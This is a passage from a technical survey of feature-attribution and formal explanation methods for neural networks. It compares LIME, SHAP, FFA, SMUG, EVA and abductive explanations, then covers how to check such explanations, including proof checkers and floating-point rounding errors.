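SHAP took less than a second per image, and on digits its ranking was nearly as close to FFA's as the ten-second estimate was. The full-size comparison favours the FFA estimates because the reference comes from a longer run of the same algorithm. In that comparison, LIME ranked pixels in almost the opposite order to the reference. There is no obvious reason for two methods that explain the same model to differ this much, so the result may partly reflect how the comparison ordered pixels with equal scores.

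Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are "quite erroneous", but this follows only if FFA is the right measure of importance. In the small network, with missing inputs set to 0, the exact Shapley values are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the same as Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, which differs from FFA by 0.6 in total even though the calculation is correct. Someone who took Shapley values as the standard could equally say that FFA was wrong by 0.6. Yu and colleagues include this condition when they conclude that good approximations are worth developing "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure of feature attribution".

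Another of its experiments supports the same conclusion. It used logistic regressions on two software defect prediction datasets, and exact FFA takes less than a second for these models. Tau was between −0.13 and 0.05. The models are simple enough that sampling errors in LIME and SHAP probably contributed little to the disagreement, so most of it must come from FFA measuring something different from what LIME and SHAP measure.

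FFA can also give surprising results. For one African American defendant in the COMPAS data, it ranked "not Asian" as the most important feature. LIME did too, but SHAP gave the feature very little weight. The dataset records each ethnic group as a separate yes-or-no feature, so the feature space includes every combination of them. Some of the importance of "not Asian" may come from rules that use it to exclude combinations that never occur in the data.

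### Using gradients to shrink a solver's problem

Some methods combine the two approaches. SMUG, the method that Sahoo and colleagues propose, uses Integrated Gradients to decide which part of a network to give to an SMT solver. They first tried encoding a whole network and asking for the smallest set of pixels that preserved the class when all the others were set to 0. With one hidden layer of 32 neurons, the solver finished on only 34 of 100 MNIST images within an hour each. (The main text gives 41, apparently from a different run.)

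SMUG encodes only some of the first layer:

1. Treat the first layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network, and compute Integrated Gradients for them from a baseline of zero.
2. Select the k neurons with the highest positive values.
3. Find the smallest set of pixels that keeps each selected neuron's activation above γ times its original value when all other pixels are 0.
4. Score each pixel in the set by adding up the values of the selected neurons that it feeds into.

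The constraints in step 3 are linear because they involve only the sums that enter the first layer. The deeper layers affect the result only by influencing which neurons are chosen.

In the small network, we can treat x1 and x4 as first-layer neurons that pass their values on unchanged. At (1, 1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 2 to x1, 2 to the first ReLU, −1 to the second and 0.2 to x4. With k = 2 and γ = 0, the selected neurons are x1 and the first ReLU, and the solver has to keep x1 and x2 + x3 above 0. The smallest sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which happen to be the abductive explanations. With γ = 0.9, x2 + x3 has to stay above 1.8, so the set becomes {x1, x2, x3}. With k = 3, the set also includes x4.

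The method does not ensure that the set is sufficient, because it tests only zero as a replacement for the missing pixels and never checks the class. In exchange, it works on much larger models. Sahoo and colleagues applied it to Inception-v1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using k = 3,000 and grouping pixels into 4 by 4 blocks.

Each method was scored by drawing a box around the pixels it highlighted, enlarging the box's contents to full size and running the classifier on them. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, so a small box with high confidence gets a low score, which is better. Across 3,304 images, the median score was −1.26 for SMUG, −1.10 for Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method for convolutional networks) and −0.29 for Integrated Gradients.

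The solver contributed little to this improvement. A version that skips step 3 and keeps every pixel feeding into the selected neurons scored −1.23. The solver did shrink the highlighted area from 43% of the image to 18%. The score is also easy to exploit, since a brute-force search for the best box reached −2.27. In a picture of a large cat next to a small copy of it, this search selected the small cat, although removing that cat hardly changed the classifier's confidence.

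### Attribution from verified bounds

EVA starts from a verifier instead. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, define the adversarial overlap as the most by which any other class's score can exceed the predicted class's when every feature may change by up to ε. A group of features is important if fixing it lowers this overlap by a lot:

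EVA(u) = overlap with everything free − overlap with u fixed

The exact overlap is hard to compute, so EVA bounds it from above with the same kind of interval and linear bounds that speed up the search for rules. It needs no sampling or search and computes the first term only once for all groups.

In the small network, the overlap is the lowest possible score with the sign reversed. With ε = 1, the lowest score is −2.5 if all inputs are free, −0.5 if x1 is fixed, −1.5 if x2 or x3 is fixed, and −2.3 if x4 is fixed. The importance values for x1 to x4 are therefore 2, 1, 1 and 0.2. Unlike the gradient, EVA assigns importance to x2 and x3, because fixing either one preserves the pair's whole contribution when the other falls to 0. With ε = 0.4, x2 + x3 can't fall below 1.2, so fixing x2 or x3 makes no difference. The values are then 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.08, and x4 ranks above x2 and x3 again.

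Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods. The table shows some of their results on MNIST. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first and measures how much of the class's score remains, while insertion adds them first. The robustness measure is lower if changing only the important pixels easily changes the class.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Time for 500 images |
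|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.071 | 0.04 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.615 | 0.074 | 1.77 s |
| Occlusion | 0.247 | 0.545 | 0.082 | 0.04 s |
| Greedy-AS (adversarial attacks) | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.061 | 335 s |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.069 | 1.29 s |

EVA was clearly best on deletion and insertion. It took about 30 times as long as the gradient or occlusion, but slightly less time than Integrated Gradients. Greedy-AS did better on robustness, but that measure uses the same type of attack that Greedy-AS uses to build its explanations. Tighter bounds improved EVA's deletion score from 0.148 with interval bounds alone to 0.089.

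The paper describes EVA as the first explanation method guaranteed to search a whole set of perturbations. That guarantee holds for the bounds but doesn't make the importance values exact. Each value is the difference between two upper bounds, so it can be too high or too low if one bound is looser than the other. However, if the bound with u fixed is below 0, no other class can overtake the predicted one, so u is a proved sufficient set within ε.

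The bounds required too much computation for an ImageNet network, so Fel and colleagues ran sampled images through most of the network, recorded the range of each neuron in a late layer, and computed bounds only for the layers after it. Sampling can miss extreme values, so this version has no guarantee. It took about 65 seconds per image and had the best insertion score by a narrow margin, but several gradient methods did better on deletion.

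### Which method suits which question

The choice of method depends first on what someone wants to know. The compute requirements in the table are only rough guides because the experiments, described above and in earlier sections, ran on different computers.

| Question | Method | Cost and model size |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond to a small change? | Gradient | Milliseconds, including for ImageNet networks |
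| What moved the score away from a chosen reference? | Integrated Gradients, SHAP | Usually under a second to minutes; large networks |
| Which features probably preserve the class? | Anchors | Seconds to minutes; needs only the model's predictions |
| Which features limit the worst case near the instance? | EVA | Milliseconds on small image networks; no guarantee on large ones |
| Which features guarantee the class? | Abductive explanation | Seconds for about 100 ReLUs, an hour or more for 230,000 |
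| How often is a feature part of such a guarantee? | FFA | Minutes to hours, mostly for tree models and tiny networks |

For a debugging tool that has to explain thousands of predictions a day, gradients or Integrated Gradients are the practical choice. Running Integrated Gradients again with a second baseline takes little compute and shows how much the ranking depends on the first. For a single contested decision by a small tabular network, an abductive explanation is feasible to compute and shows whether the listed features were enough to guarantee the prediction. If the network is too large for a full search but a verifier can still handle single queries, it can check an anchor with one query, whereas deletion on an MNIST image takes 784.

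Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also see guarantees and certificates as the main advantage of exact solvers over gradient-based heuristics, and scale as the main obstacle. They report that better algorithms and hardware have together made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The size limits in the table are therefore likely to rise.

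## Checking an explanation before relying on it

A finished explanation may consist only of a list of features and a statement that they guarantee the prediction. The recipient can check most of this without repeating the search. Checking a rule with k features takes k + 1 queries. The first fixes all k features and should be unsatisfiable. Each of the others frees a different feature while keeping the rest of the rule fixed, and should be satisfiable. For {x1, x2} in the small network, this takes three queries. Ignatiev and colleagues note that if the first query is satisfiable, the solver can go on to list further counterexamples, which show when the rule fails.

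Without a solver, one can test a rule by running matching inputs through the network. Suppose a faulty program returned {x1, x4}. If x2 and x3 are random numbers between 0 and 1, 4.5% of the matching inputs get a "no", so 100 random ones would expose the error with 99% probability. Rare exceptions are harder to find. The rule "x1 at least 0.74 and x2 = 1" is slightly too wide, because x1 has to be above 0.75. Only about 0.2% of its matching inputs are exceptions, so a random sample of 100 would miss them all more than 80% of the time. Extreme values are a better test here. The input (0.74, 1, 0, 0) has a score of −0.02, which refutes the rule.

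### Proofs that a second program can check

An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no counterexample to check it with, and verifiers are complex programs that can have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues consider proving a whole verifier correct close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program, the proof checker, then checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for neural networks, and Marabou now supports it.

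The proof follows the verifier's case splits. In each case, only linear constraints remain, and the proof lists a multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives an impossible inequality. A classical theorem, the Farkas lemma, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The proof for {x1, x2} has three cases:

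| ReLUs | What the query requires | What to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First off | 1 + x3 ≤ 0 | −x3 ≤ 0 | 1 ≤ 0 |
| First on, second off | 0.5 + x3 + 0.2·x4 ≤ 0 | −x3 ≤ 0 and 0.2 times −x4 ≤ 0 | 0.5 ≤ 0 |
| Both on | 0.5 + 0.2·x4 ≤ 0 | 0.2 times −x4 ≤ 0 | 0.5 ≤ 0 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and redoes the sums. If a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong answer, a sum won't give a contradiction and the user gets a warning. The rule could still be valid despite the warning, because sometimes only the proof is flawed.

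Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and could itself make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved its core correct. The new checker doesn't scale as well as the original. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format based on exact fractions that would work with any solver.

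Proofs can be extremely large because the verifier records many intermediate bounds that the proof doesn't need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove these bounds. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer. An explanation needs only one proof, for the final set, even if the search produced hundreds of "unsatisfiable" answers. But Isac and colleagues count only a handful of attempts to make verifiers produce proofs. If no proof is available, the next best check is to repeat the query with a different verifier.

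### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a correct proof is usually about a network that calculates with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation.

In the small network, the rule "x1 above 0.75 and x2 = 1" guarantees a "yes" in exact arithmetic, but not always in single precision. The next single-precision number after 0.75 is 0.75 + 2⁻²⁴. If x1 has this value, x2 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the exact score is 2⁻²³, or about 0.0000001, which is a "yes". A computer that adds the terms from left to right first gets 2.5 + 2⁻²³, which single precision can't represent. It rounds this to 2.5, then subtracts 2.5 and gets 0, which is a "no". If the program subtracts 2.5 before adding the ReLU terms, no precision is lost and the answer is "yes".

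Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such failures in image classifiers. They darkened each image until a complete verifier could only just prove it robust. Then they took the allowed image that came closest to changing the class and randomly altered its pixels by tiny amounts. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. These numbers don't show how often ordinary guarantees fail, because every image had been adjusted to the limit of what the verifier could prove.

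Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier on ordinary images. The certifier bounds how fast a network's scores can change and does its own calculations exactly. Murray searched for false guarantees on three normally trained networks and found none at the standard radii.

Murray then manipulated the networks by adding a large number to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors much larger. For example, single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 100 million to the small network's score and subtracting it again would erase the score. The manipulated MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now refuted 24 of its 9,549 guarantees. For a manipulated CIFAR-10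 network, the search refuted 370 guarantees, or 7.9%.

For a network from a trusted source, it is usually enough to compare the lowest score the rule allows with the size of the rounding errors. The rule for {x1, x2} allows no score below 0.5, which is millions of times larger than the error in the example above. Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed margin, such as verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, because someone who controls the weights can also make the errors larger. Murray's certifier instead computes a bound on the rounding error for each network. It takes milliseconds per input, but so far Murray has tested it only on fully connected networks.

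Networks from an untrusted source are a bigger problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the proof then applies to the exact network and not the deployed one. Having the network file may not be enough either, because common exchange formats such as ONNX leave out implementation details that verification would need (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025).

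### Bugs in the explainer and differences in definition

Marques-Silva argues that the guarantees of logic-based explanation matter only if people can check the programs for bugs. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported many incorrect results from PyXAI, a library that explains tree-based models. In *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirm one bug. PyXAI applied the tie-break rule wrongly when equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for each class, which made some explanations incorrect. The developers have fixed this bug and attribute most of the other discrepancies to different definitions.

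Their example is a model that says "yes" to patients who are over 5 and either at most 30 or unvaccinated. An abductive explanation, in the sense used so far, fixes features at their exact values, and the only one for an unvaccinated 25-year-old is "age = 25". PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions inside the trees, so it returns "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The second rule is valid, but a test that counts features rejects it as not minimal, because it uses two features when fixing age at 25 is enough. Anyone checking an explanation therefore has to know which definition the program uses before calling the explanation wrong.

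One can also prove an explainer correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* does this for monotone classifiers with the proof assistant Coq, and extracts the working program from the proofs. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) addresses how to list explanations for the same kind of classifier. The small network is monotone, but most neural networks aren't, and for those, rechecking each explanation is easier than certifying the program that found it.

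### Empty and oversized explanations

An empty explanation usually means the radius is too small to be informative, so a larger one may help. But it can also come from a mistake in the constraints. If someone enters "x3 ≥ 2" for the small network, where x3 can't exceed 1, no input is allowed. Every query is then unsatisfiable, and deletion frees all four features. To rule this out, one can check that the instance satisfies the constraints.

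If an explanation contains nearly every feature, the radius may be too large, or the verifier may have run out of time. You can tell which by counting the features that have a counterexample. In an example from De Palma and colleagues, a rule for breast cancer data fixes three of nine features, but the verifier found a counterexample for only one and timed out on the other two, which might be unnecessary. Someone who gets such a rule can give the verifier more time on those two. If nearly every feature has a counterexample, more time won't help much, although a different traversal order or a smaller radius might.

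### One rule among many

A valid, minimal rule may still be one of thousands. Repeating the deletion in random orders can reveal some of the others. In the small network, x1 stays in every run, while x2 stays only if the algorithm tries deleting x3 before x2. After five random orders, there is a 1 in 16 chance that either x2 or x3 has not appeared in any rule.

A report could therefore state how many runs each feature appeared in. These counts only estimate which features matter and can differ from FFA, because random orders may reach some explanations more often than others. As with an unfinished FFA run, a count of zero doesn't rule a feature out, and confirming that a feature is necessary takes one more query even if it appeared in every run.

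Whoever chooses the order can also present a true but selective explanation. If x3 were an applicant's postcode, a bank could try to free x3 first and report the rule for {x1, x2}. The rule is valid, but it hides that the postcode could have replaced x2. An auditor concerned about x3 should ask for a second run that tries to free x3 last. In the small network, this returns {x1, x3}.

Constraints between features may make some of the alternatives redundant, as in the examples from Cooper and Amgoud. If x2 and x3 were always equal in practice, for example, the rules for {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} would apply to the same real inputs.

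### What a sufficient set doesn't mean

Readers can also misunderstand a correct rule. In the rule for {x1, x2}, x2 made no difference to this prediction, because changing it alone has no effect on the score. A reader could still easily take the rule to mean "the answer is yes because x2 is 1". The rule also doesn't identify causes outside the network. If x2 stands for a repayment record, for example, the rule doesn't show that repaying past loans causes people to repay the next one.

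The rule is also not the only reason for the prediction, and an input can get a "yes" without meeting it. The rule for {x1, x3} guarantees the same answer, and the input (0.9, 1, 1, 1) gets a "yes" although neither rule covers it. A reader may also wrongly treat one feature as decisive. In a credit model that Bassan and colleagues use as an example, a user might conclude from a plot that one feature alone ensures a positive result, although small changes to either of two others can reverse it. In the small network, x1 is in every explanation, but the input (1, 0, 0, 1) still gets a "no".

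Finally, a rule about inputs doesn't describe the network's internal computation. This network has one ReLU instead of two:

score = 2·x1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3) + 0.2·x4 − 1.5

The other network gives the same score as the small network for every allowed input, so both have the same abductive explanations.

Circuit discovery is the search for internal units and connections that are enough to reproduce a network's behaviour. A proof about a circuit concerns what happens when parts of the network are removed or replaced, which a rule about the inputs doesn't cover. For example, no rule about x1 to x4 implies that the small network still outputs "yes" for (1, 1, 1, 1) without its second ReLU.

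Experiments, rather than proofs, are needed to show whether people avoid these mistakes. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested whether 54 participants could identify defective models from feature attributions. Its results may not apply to abductive explanations, because feature scores and guaranteed rules can lead to different mistakes. A similar study of rules could show people {x1, x2} and ask what happens when x2 changes, or whether some other input would also get a "yes".

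### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs to know to check a rule, with the entries for {x1, x2} as an example.

| Item | Entry for the small network |
|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | Every feature from 0 to 1, with no other constraints |
| Output property | The class stays "yes"; the lowest possible score is 0.5 |
| Verifier | Name and version, whether it is complete, whether a proof is available, and the arithmetic used by the verifier and the deployed network |
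| Timeouts | None; otherwise, the features that stayed fixed without a counterexample |
| Traversal order | x4, x3, x2, x1; the reverse order gives {x1, x3} |
| Minimality | Minimal, with counterexamples (0, 1, 0, 0) for x1 and (1, 0, 0, 0) for x2; also a smallest explanation |
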